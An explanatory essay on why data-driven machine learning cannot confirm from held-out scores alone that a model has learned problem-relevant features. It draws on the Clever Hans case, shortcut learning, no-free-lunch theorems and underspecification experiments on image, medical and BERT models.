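# Why data-driven machine learning cannot verify by itself that it has learned problem-relevant relationships

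## What does it mean for a model to learn the relevant relationship?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. A programmer collects inputs together with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs closely match those answers. People then judge the model by how often it is right on further examples. They cannot tell from that figure which properties of the input the model depends on, or whether those properties are relevant to the problem. When a model gets right answers from cues unrelated to the task, researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. The case is more than a century old but still worth describing in some detail, because the man who solved it ran good experiments and published the numbers.

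### The horse that seemed to calculate

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, rewarding him with bread and carrots. By 1904 Hans was performing daily in a courtyard, free of charge, answering mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten. He seemed to read German, tell the time, know the calendar and name musical notes, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Fraud did not fit the evidence, because strangers got right answers while von Osten was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, examined the performance over two days and found no trick.

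The psychologist Carl Stumpf then investigated, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that autumn. The full account appeared in German in 1907 and in English as *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He held up number cards that only the horse could see and compared the results with those for cards the questioner had also seen. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody knew the total. They then repeated each problem with the total known. Later, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and varied whether it could see the questioner.

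| Test | Right answers in the usual condition | Right answers in the changed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Number cards, questioner knows or does not know the number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Sums, questioner knows or does not know the total | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Blinders, horse sees or does not see the questioner | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

Hans needed to see a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst found out why by watching the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for three plus four but kept still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst concluded that the horse could not count,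 read or calculate, and that its skill was "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education".

Hans's score was accurate, since he did give many people right answers day after day, but only a changed test showed what produced them. Von Osten also had a reason for his belief. According to a supplement that Stumpf wrote for the book, Hans had begun to solve problems that had not come up in his lessons, and von Osten took this as proof that he had grasped what numbers mean. This was reasonable evidence against rote learning, but it was no evidence against the explanation that Hans was responding to head movements, because the questioner still knew the answers to the new problems.

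A changed test can still mislead if it doesn't remove the cue. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of the 108 tests with them nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Pfungst remarks that anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs, and several observers had made this mistake.

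### Supervised learning

Most of the argument about machine learning concerns supervised learning, where every training example comes with its answer. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, uses the example of a spam filter. The training data are N pairs, each with an input x, such as the text of an email, and a label y, here "spam" or "not spam". The model is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction f(x). A feature is any property of the input that the model can use to make its prediction, whether or not people have a name for it. A particular word in an email is a feature, and so is a faint regularity in a photograph's pixels that no person would notice.

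Training needs a measure of error. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) gives the cost of predicting f(x) when the right answer is y; the simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Ideally one would choose the f with the lowest expected loss over everything the model could meet, each case weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can compute that quantity, as Montavon (2024), in *Learning Objectives, Clever Hans, and Explainable AI*, points out, because nobody knows the true distribution of cases. What people have is a finite set of examples, so they minimise the average loss on those:

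(1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)]

This is empirical risk minimisation. The formula contains inputs, labels and predictions, but no term for how a prediction came about. Two functions that make the same predictions on the N examples get the same value, even if one depends on the wording of the email and the other on the hour it arrived. Von Osten similarly gave his horse a carrot for the right number of taps, whatever had made the horse stop.

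A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence by itself, because a flexible enough function can memorise them. The standard safeguard is the held-out test, in which one sets aside a random part of the data, trains the model on the rest, and counts how often the finished model is right on the part set aside. The test treats the data as coming from a probability distribution P over inputs and labels, called the training distribution. The usual assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), which means that each one is drawn from the same P and no draw influences another. Grote and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, if the test examples played no part in choosing the model, the score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on further draws from P, and with a large test set it is unlikely to be far off.

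That is a real guarantee, and it deals with memorising. It is also a guarantee about P only, and about accuracy only.

### Relevant features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small neural network, a model composed of layers of simple computing units, was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules would have fitted the original pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.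 No test on pictures of the original kind can distinguish between these rules.

Three definitions follow from cases of this sort.

- A relevant feature is one whose link to the label belongs to the problem and is expected to hold wherever the model will be used. In the toy experiment that is shape.
- A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but is not part of the problem, such as the link between position and shape.
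- A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the training distribution by using a spurious correlation. The network's rule was a shortcut.

The strength of a correlation has no bearing on whether it is spurious, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues against definitions that tie spuriousness to weak prediction. In the star pictures, for example, a spurious correlation with position predicted the label perfectly. The survey also distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations, using the example of a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds by the look of the bird. Some correlations exist in the world, such as the one between watery backgrounds and waterbirds, which spend more time on water. Others come from how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.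 (In a well-known real case, an image classifier relied on a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses.) More careful collection would remove the signature but not the correlation between waterbirds and water.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviews how 287 papers use the word and finds that very few rely on a formal causal definition. The criterion is whether the correlation generalises to unseen data in 44% of the papers, and whether it is relevant to the task in 36%. Less common criteria are whether using the correlation does harm (28%) and whether a person would use it (18%). Some papers use more than one criterion. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, rely on the first, calling correlations spurious because they tend to change when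 real-world data shift.

A feature can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The watery background also appears in most new photographs of waterbirds, but it is irrelevant if the task is to judge the bird by its body. Human practice is not a safe standard either. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine one may want a model that does better than people, and such a model could well use something people overlook. The definition of a relevant feature given above is fairly strict because the link must both belong to the problem and be expected to hold in use.

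### Relevance depends on the purpose

Whether a relationship is relevant depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose chest X-rays from many hospitals carry faint traces of the type of scanner that took them. Scanner type is irrelevant to diagnosing a patient, because the choice of machine doesn't change whether the lungs are ill. It may still correlate with the diagnosis if one hospital treats sicker people than another and uses a different scanner, and a model could then use it as a shortcut. Now suppose a health authority wants to predict how many patients each hospital will treat next month. If large hospitals own different scanners from small ones, scanner type indicates hospital size, and the model should use it.

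In that example the label changes along with the purpose, but it doesn't have to. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that one could decide to classify the bird photographs by habitat instead of by the bird's characteristics. The background then becomes the relevant feature and the bird's body becomes the source of the spurious correlation, while every picture and label can stay the same. Therefore, no calculation on the pictures and labels alone can separate the relevant features from the others, and someone has to supply the purpose from outside the data.

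Geirhos and colleagues doubt that people can write the purpose down in full for the training procedure when a problem is complex, because they usually cannot formalise the solution they intend. This difficulty is a large part of why people turn to machine learning.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this subject often confuse the relationship that holds in the world with the one the model uses. The definitions above separate them. A correlation can be called spurious before any model exists, because that is a claim about the data and the problem. A shortcut is something a particular model takes, and a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that the model doesn't use.

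The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can determine whether scanner type is related to a disease from medical knowledge, experiments and data from other places. To determine whether a particular model responds to scanner type, they need to examine the model, for instance by changing the traces of the scanner in an image and seeing whether the prediction changes.

With Hans, only one of these questions was open. Everybody knew the sum of two fifths and one half, so Pfungst only had to find out what the horse was using. In machine learning, both questions are often open. Grote and colleagues point out that people's causal knowledge of a field is often incomplete, so outside the textbook cases it can be hard to tell whether relying on a given statistical relationship makes a model more or less robust. A radiologist who learns that a model responds to a faint texture near the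 edge of the lung may still have no idea whether the texture is an early sign of disease or a by-product of how one hospital stores its images.

### The thesis

With these terms, the thesis that data-driven learning cannot verify its own relevance comes to three claims.

1. Training does not guarantee that a model learns relevant features. Empirical risk minimisation favours whatever lowers the average loss on the examples, and a spurious correlation can do that as well as a relevant feature can.
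2. Representative data, meaning data that match a stated target population in a stated respect, matter a good deal but prove nothing about which features the model uses. A perfectly representative sample of bird photographs would still show most waterbirds near water.
3. On a concrete task the failure is hard to detect from scores, because a shortcut earns a high score for as long as the spurious correlation lasts.

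A given model may have learned exactly what its builders hoped for, but the training procedure and the held-out score together cannot confirm it. This does not imply that models usually take shortcuts.

People often also conclude that one must look at what the model uses. Montavon, for example, argues that accurate predictions can depend on the wrong features, that the model may start to make errors once those features are missing, and that explanation methods can help a user notice this by reporting what in the input or inside the model produced an output. The conclusion seems plausible, but it goes beyond the three claims. Pfungst found the cue his horse was using without looking inside the animal, by changing the conditions and watching the questioner. He did not need to guess the cue correctly at the start. Stumpf had expected an involuntary whisper, and the tests with blinders pointed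 to sight before anyone had noticed a head move. But Pfungst had one horse and only a handful of senses to rule out, and he could repeat his tests as often as the horse tolerated them. A photograph contains far more features that a model could use, most of them without names, and it is an open question how well the same method would work there.

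## What does a high score on held-out data prove?

The guarantee behind a held-out score can be put in numbers.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a finished model gets 9,500 of 10,000 held-out examples right. Its true accuracy on the training distribution P is the probability that it is right on one further draw from P. This need not be exactly 95%, since another 10,000 examples would have given a slightly different count. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, limits the likely size of the gap. For n test examples and any margin t,

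probability that the score is off by t or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For n = 10,000 this is 0.0136, so the score lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. With 100 test examples the margin is ten times as wide. The result holds for any P and any model, and can be applied without understanding the model.

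In practice, it is hard to keep the test examples from influencing the choice of model. Grote and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, people can use a test set only once. If someone compares 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, the margin of error that covers all of them grows to about 2.3 percentage points, which is still tolerable. But if they use each score to adjust the next model, this calculation no longer applies, and the final score may overstate how well the model performs. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports the complaint that researchers may overfit in this way to benchmarks, the shared test sets on which they compare models, and so build models that rely on artefacts in the data.

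A test set can reward a shortcut even when it isn't overused. A laboratory that used its test set exactly once would get an unbiased estimate of accuracy on P, but the model could still achieve that accuracy by relying on a watermark, because the watermark is in the test images too.

Features appear in neither the inequality nor the training loss. Accuracy is also an average, so a model can be wrong about every patient with a rare form of a disease and still score 99% if those patients make up 1% of the total.

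The guarantee also covers only P, the distribution the data came from. Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2022) conclude in *Quantitative probing* that a held-out test cannot validate predictions about interventions, because an intervention changes the process that generates the data. Removing the watermark would be an intervention, so a held-out test cannot show whether a model would still be right without it. Pfungst answered such a question about Hans by fitting the blinders, and more performances in the courtyard could not have answered it.

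### A toy case with a lesion and a watermark

Suppose a model has to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, half of the lesions are malignant, and the model can use two features. The shape of the lesion matches the label in 90% of the photographs. A watermark, which the clinic happens to print mostly on photographs of malignant lesions, matches the label in 95%. Each feature's error rate is the same for malignant and benign lesions, and the two features err independently. On average, 1,000 photographs divide as follows.

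| Shape | Watermark | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| wrong | right | 95 |
| right | wrong | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

The shape and the watermark indicate the same class in 860 of the 1,000 photographs, and that class is correct in 855 of them. In the other 140, the watermark indicates the correct class 95 times and the shape 45 times. A classifier that has only these two features can therefore average at most 855 + 95 = 950 correct answers in 1,000, which it achieves by always following the watermark. Shape should affect only its confidence, which should be 99% when the two features agree and 68% when they don't.

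A procedure that correctly minimises the average loss will therefore learn the watermark rule. Collecting ten times as many photographs from the same clinic only makes this result more certain, and so does a held-out test. On 10,000 held-out photographs, the watermark rule scores close to 95% and the shape rule close to 90%, a difference far too large to be chance.

Suppose both rules are used at another clinic, which prints the watermark on half its photographs at random. The watermark rule's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. The shape rule's accuracy stays at 90%, provided that lesions look the same there. If more than one photograph in nine comes from the new clinic, the shape rule is more accurate overall.

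For someone who will only use the model at the original clinic, 95% accuracy is better than 90%. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model gives its user knowledge. According to Grote and colleagues, Vandenburgh holds that guaranteed accuracy is not enough and that a model must register the right features and predict correctly in counterfactual situations. The watermark rule fails this condition. Buijsman, whom they also discuss, requires only that a model be reliable in a local range of circumstances wide enough that the link between input and output is more than an accident. Whether the watermark rule meets this requirement depends on how different a clinic can be and still count as local, which a held-out score cannot determine.

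### When the features always agree

With these error rates, the two rules disagree on 14% of the photographs, so a few hundred examples are enough to tell which predicts better at the original clinic. If shape and watermark both agreed with the label every time, as shape and position did in the pictures of stars and moons, both rules would score 100% in training and on held-out data, and no sample of any size could separate them. The rule a learning method returns would then depend on something other than the data, and could even vary with the random starting point of the training run.

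Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the same situation with images of digits. In all the images available for training, every 0 has a red background and every 1 a blue one, but in the images the model is later used on, the colours are swapped. Under their theory, a problem is learnable only if informative features that are stable across the available sources of data remain stable across all the sources the model will be used on. Background colour breaks this condition because its link to the digit is stable in training and then reverses. They remark that without prior knowledge, nobody can tell from the training data whether the task is to distinguish digits or colours.

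I.i.d. samples of two quantities are also not enough to determine which one causes the other. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from this well-known result. Data from varying environments can help.

### How many examples separate two candidates?

Two candidate relationships more often nearly agree on the training data than agree exactly. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) works out how many examples it takes to tell such relationships apart when the labels are numbers with random noise.

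The inputs x come from a training distribution that covers only a limited range. Each label is either g₁(x) plus noise or g₂(x) plus noise, where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and nobody knows which of the two functions is the true one. The functions are observationally equivalent to within ε if

√(average of (g₁(x) − g₂(x))² over the training distribution) ≤ ε

The definition puts no limit on how far they differ outside the range. Suppose someone now applies any method whatever to n examples and names either g₁ or g₂. The method may do better when one of them is true than when the other is, so take the less favourable case. The probability of naming the right function is then at most

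Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5. The bound applies to training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation (repeated testing, each time on a different held-out part of the data), because each is calculated from the same examples.

For fixed inputs, the n labels form a point in n-dimensional space, which the noise scatters around one of two centres, one for g₁ and one for g₂. The best possible method chooses the nearer centre, which succeeds with probability Φ(d / 2σ), where d is the distance between the centres. Averaged over the random inputs, d² is at most n × ε², because each example contributes its own squared difference. The success probability rises more and more slowly as d² grows, so random variation in the inputs cannot push its average above the bound.

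Take noise of σ = 0.2 and functions that differ by ε = 0.01, a twentieth of the noise.

| Examples | Highest chance of a right choice, ε = 0.01 | Same, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

More data help only when the candidate functions differ somewhere within the training range. The figures are upper limits because they assume that both functions are already known and that the only task is to choose between them. A learning method that searches through millions of functions may do much worse.

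### What happens outside the range

Aguilar and colleagues also tested how models behave beyond their training data. In the simplest experiment, the target was the sine function on inputs from −π to π. On that range, the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880, the start of the sine's Taylor series, typically differs from the sine by only 0.0016. Outside that range the two diverge quickly, and at 3π the sine is 0 while the polynomial is about 796.

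Two neural networks of identical design were trained on values of the sine function. One received x as its input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Within the training range, both had an average error of 0.3% of the target's average size. Between π and 3π, outside that range, the error stayed at 0.3% for the network given sin x and cos x but rose to 155.9% for the network given only x.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because one of the successful network's two inputs was already the right answer, and the network had only to pass it on. By choosing those inputs, the researchers built in the assumption that the pattern repeats, which was true. If the polynomial had been correct beyond π, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8%. The network with plain x followed neither curve and levelled off. The experiment shows that two models with the same error inside the range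 can have errors that differ about five-hundredfold outside it. It doesn't illustrate the bound, because it had no noise and anyone comparing the two formulas could have told them apart, as the researchers acknowledge.

Another of their experiments shows the role of the assumption more clearly. The curves x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between, but at x = 10 they reach 100 and 262,144. The researchers took noisy examples between 1 and 2 from one curve or the other, fitted a straight line after taking logarithms, and compared its predictions from 2 to 10 with both curves. Taking logarithms of both x and y means assuming a power law such as x², and taking them of y alone means assuming exponential growth.

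| Source of the examples | Assumption | Error within the range | Error beyond it, against x² | Error beyond it, against 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | power law | 1.0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | exponential | 3.2% | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| 4^(x−1) | power law | 3.1% | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | exponential | 1.1% | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

The predictions followed the assumption, whichever curve had produced the examples. Under the power-law assumption, a line fitted to examples of exponential growth came within 5.6% of x², the wrong curve. Within the range of the examples, however, the correct assumption had the smaller error, about 1% against 3%, so a careful held-out comparison would have favored it in this case.

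Cross-validation does not always pick the right features. In one test with examples of the sine function, the researchers used it to choose among four sets of input features: sin x with cos x, two sets of powers of x, and plain x. It chose the sine and cosine in 244 of 300 trials and powers of x in the other 56. When the researchers instead scored the candidates on data from just outside the range of the examples, they got the right choice in all 300 trials. This is a good remedy when such data is available. In a further test, with periodic targets in several dimensions, features whose frequency was wrong by 10% gave a slightly lower error than the exact features within the range, but an error about 30 times higher outside it.

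Pretrained models, which have already been trained on a large body of other data, depended just as much on assumptions. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, had an error of 226.2% beyond the range when it was given examples of the sine with plain x. The error fell to 0.1% when the table contained columns for sin x and cos x, although the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) were the same. TimesFM, which forecasts time series, had an error of 8.9% with the plain series and 1.0% with sin x and cos x added. Its pretraining had apparently left it with a tendency to predict repeating patterns, which happened to suit the sine. It also predicted a wave when the examples came from the polynomial, and had an error of 99.8%.

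Supplying the right features was not always enough. For the examples from x², TabPFN's error was 85.4% with the correct logarithms, about the same as without them, because TabPFN does not predict beyond the range of labels it was given.

These are small numerical problems with known answers, but the researchers found a similar pattern in tissue images from hospitals that stain their slides differently. They trained a network on images from three hospitals to tell tumour from normal tissue. On other images from those hospitals, its AUC was 0.998, meaning a random tumour image got a higher score than a random normal one 99.8% of the time. At a hospital left out of the training, the AUC was 0.754. It rose to 0.984 when they first converted every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light. An arbitrary colour change of the same mathematical form instead lowered it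 to 0.631. The improvement therefore depended on choosing a suitable correction, and the researchers chose it because they already knew from pathology, before looking at any score, that the colour of the dye has nothing to do with cancer.

### Hume and Goodman

David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century when he asked what justifies the expectation that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, because it could fail without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because an argument from past successes to future ones already relies on that resemblance.

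In machine learning, the i.i.d. assumption plays the role of Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past. Anyone who applies Hoeffding's inequality to the next patient assumes that this patient comes from P, the distribution of the held-out examples. A held-out score cannot confirm this because it is based only on examples from P.

In the twentieth century Nelson Goodman added a problem that remains even if we accept Hume's principle. He used the word "grue", which applies to a thing if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Assuming that past patterns continue doesn't help us choose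 between them, because both are past patterns. In the terms of Aguilar and colleagues, the two hypotheses are observationally equivalent with ε = 0, like the shape rule and the watermark rule when both features always match the label.

Most people reasonably dismiss "grue" as contrived, but on grounds that don't come from the emeralds. The watermark is a harder case. It is an ordinary visible property that takes one word to name and is, if anything, simpler than the shape of a lesion, so rejecting contrived hypotheses would not rule it out.

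### No free lunch, and a reply

David Wolpert gave this kind of doubt a mathematical form in the 1990s, in what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oats. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Someone who has tried six kinds wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible outcomes. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right in one outcome, exactly one is right in two, and neither is right in the last. Every prediction method therefore has an average accuracy of 50% across the four outcomes.

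Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, even cross-validation has no better formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which selects the candidate with the worst validation score.

Critics objected to the averaging because it gives every way the world could be the same weight, which guarantees from the outset that observed cases are no guide to the rest. In a 1995 reply, Rao and colleagues called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert answered that people who use an algorithm have to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is Wolpert's, since he introduced the equal weights and never justified them.

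They do accept a weaker result that needs no averaging. Any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm must therefore have an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well.

Their main reply is that many standard methods need more than data. Empirical risk minimisation also needs a person to supply a hypothesis class, the set of functions it searches. The method is justified relative to that class. If the class contains M functions, the function with the fewest training errors has an expected error rate that exceeds the best in the class by at most √(ln M / 2n), whatever P is. For a million functions and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. By the same mathematics, choosing the function with the most training errors leads towards the worst function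 in the class. Minimising training errors is therefore better in a clear sense than maximising them, although the result still assumes i.i.d. data.

No hypothesis class has an unconditional justification. In discussing whether learning theory supports a preference for simple hypotheses, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise says that a method can be justified relative to a class, but that no class works well in every situation.

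In the lesion photographs, what the method learns depends heavily on the person who chooses the class. Suppose the class contains both the shape rule and the watermark rule, with the original error rates of 10% and 5%. The theorem then guarantees an accuracy close to 95%, which the method reaches by following the watermark. If someone crops the watermark out of every photograph, the method can no longer use that rule, and the theorem guarantees about 90%, which the method reaches by following shape. Both guarantees are correct, and only someone who knows that the watermark is not part of the disease has a reason to prefer the lower one.

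Aguilar and colleagues insist that their result is not another no-free-lunch theorem. The usual response to no-free-lunch theorems is to assume that the world is regular, for example that similar inputs have similar labels. This assumption doesn't distinguish the sine from its polynomial, because both curves are smooth and simple. Data from beyond the training range do distinguish them, but would not help in Wolpert's random universe. The contrast is fair as long as the assumption allows both curves. Assuming that the pattern repeats, for example, would rule out the polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues agree, and add that data from within the training range cannot show which assumption of this sort is correct.

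Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the choice of class still needs a justification, which will rest on earlier assumptions that need their own. They expect these justifications to soon fall outside machine learning, since people reached most of those assumptions by other means. In the example, the justification would come from what dermatologists know about lesions. They also warn that this account fits deep neural networks less well, because people disagree about where the method ends and the class begins in these networks. A large network can represent the shape rule, the watermark rule and many others, so choosing a neural network as the class excludes very little. If training regularly produces one of these rules and not another, that must be mostly due to how the training works.

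## When several relationships fit equally well, which one does the model learn?

A neural network starts training with random weights and sees the examples in a random order, both controlled by a number called the random seed. Experiments have found that when several rules fit the data equally well, the seed can determine which one the model learns. They have also found that the training procedure can favour the same rule in every run.

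### Two causes of failure

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a model that scores well on held-out data may fail in use.

In a structural failure, the shortcut predicts better on the training distribution than the relevant features do, so the best-scoring model has to use it. One skin lesion classifier relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so even an ideal predictor for those photographs would use the ink. In practice the model would help make the diagnosis, before any ink was drawn. The clinic with the 95% watermark is another example.

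The other cause is underspecification, which means a training procedure can return many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently in use. One of these models may rely on the relevant features, but its score gives no reason to choose it over the others. D'Amour and colleagues think this situation is common, because in many perception tasks the relevant features are enough to determine the label with high certainty.

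Retraining can distinguish structural failure from underspecification. If structural failure were the only cause, two models trained by the same procedure should show the same defects, whereas underspecification allows them to fail in different ways. The two also differ in whether a repair reduces accuracy. A model that stops using the watermark gets a lower held-out score, but under underspecification good and bad models score equally well, so choosing a good one loses no accuracy.

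### Two epidemics that begin alike

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give contains no neural network. A standard model of epidemics divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

β × (S/N) × I − I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so the susceptible fraction S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. With β = 0.4 and D = 5, the growth rate is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, it is also 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day, so infections double about every three and a half days in both cases.

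Infections peak when new infections no longer outnumber recoveries, which happens once S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). If almost everyone was susceptible at the start, the equations give the share of the population infected at the peak as 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). That is about 15% for the first pair of values, where βD is 2, and about 30% for the second, where it is 3. A hospital planner would need about twice as many beds in the second case.

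D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks. The fitted values depended on the starting value of D. Two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The equations were exactly right in this simulation, so a wrong model could not have caused the difference. Epidemiologists deal with this problem by using other evidence, such as the course of the infection in individual patients for D and patterns of contact between people for β.

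### Retraining with another random seed

Nobody can write down the equally good alternatives for a large neural network, as one can for β and D. D'Amour and colleagues therefore produced some by training the same model several times, changing only the random seed. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests, which use data chosen to show whether a model has a particular required behaviour.

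The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photographs of ImageNet. They also fine-tuned (further trained) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, for this task. They stress-tested the models on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

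| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

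The ResNet-50 copies differed about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures predicted little or nothing about its score on damaged ones. The evidence from ObjectNet is weaker, because the ResNet-50 copies differed only about twice as much there as on ImageNet, and for BiT the ordinary score partly predicted the ObjectNet score.

But the seed explains only a small part of these failures. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated pictures, far more than the copies differed from one another, so most of the weakness was common to all 50. Some loss was unavoidable because pixelation destroys information.

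The medical experiments were smaller, with ten models each. In the first, the models detected diabetic eye disease and differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). A similar test on models for skin conditions was less conclusive. The models differed more than chance would suggest on one skin type (p = 0.03) but not on three others, and the researchers call these results exploratory.

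The genetic experiment used 1,000 linear models that predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of them and score about the same, even if that variant has no effect on the eye. D'Amour and colleagues sampled different variants from these groups for each model. All the models did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two sets of participants was 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. A standard method of choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the others.

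One experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The original training was run five times with different random seeds, and each result was fine-tuned 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, a sentence about a doctor walking was compared with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. This was repeated for many professions, and the difference between the two similarity ratings was correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The models' ratings agreed about equally well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but their correlation with women's employment ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, deciding which noun a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work that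 compared different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed had about as much effect as changing the type of model.

The random seed used in the original training also mattered. Models fine-tuned from the same original run tended to have similar gender correlations, especially in the pronoun task. Someone who fine-tunes a public model may therefore inherit a tendency that its makers did not choose and could not have detected from its accuracy.

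### Equal scores and conflicting answers

Models with equal scores can disagree about individual cases even on data from the training distribution, a conflict researchers call predictive multiplicity. On average, two of the ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. If the ImageNet pictures were medical scans, changing the seed would change the diagnosis of about one patient in six. Still, the copies tend to get the same pictures wrong. If their mistakes were independent, two copies with 75.9% accuracy would disagree on at least 37% of the ImageNet pictures.

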